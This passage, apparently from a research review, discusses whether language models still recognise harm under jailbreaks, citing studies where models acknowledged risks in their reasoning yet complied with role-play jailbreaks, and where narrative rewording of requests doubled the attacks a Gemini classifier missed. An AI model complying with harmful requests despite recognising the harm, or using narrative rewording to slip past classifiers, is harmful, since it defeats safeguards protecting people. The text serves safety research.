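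A model that mentions the harm without being asked avoids this problem. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied role-play jailbreaks. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, it found models that acknowledged the safety risks in their written reasoning but complied anyway. No question prompted the acknowledgement and nobody had altered the weights, so this is more direct evidence that a model still recognizes harm under a prompt jailbreak than any of the experiments on altered models. It still doesn't show how strongly the model registered the harm. A safety-trained model may mention risks out of habit, and it could do so even if it perceived less harm than it would in a plain request.

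A model's judgement of harm can also change as it reasons. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) finds that reasoning models can recognise harm and that their safety failures arise mainly in later reasoning steps. A model that acknowledges harm early, as in the cases Yong and Bach recorded, may therefore not still perceive the same harm when it begins its answer.

Asking the model directly also gives some evidence about jailbreaks that reword the request. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the text, known jailbreaks hardly changed its answers, but rewriting the request as a narrative more than doubled the share of attacks it missed.
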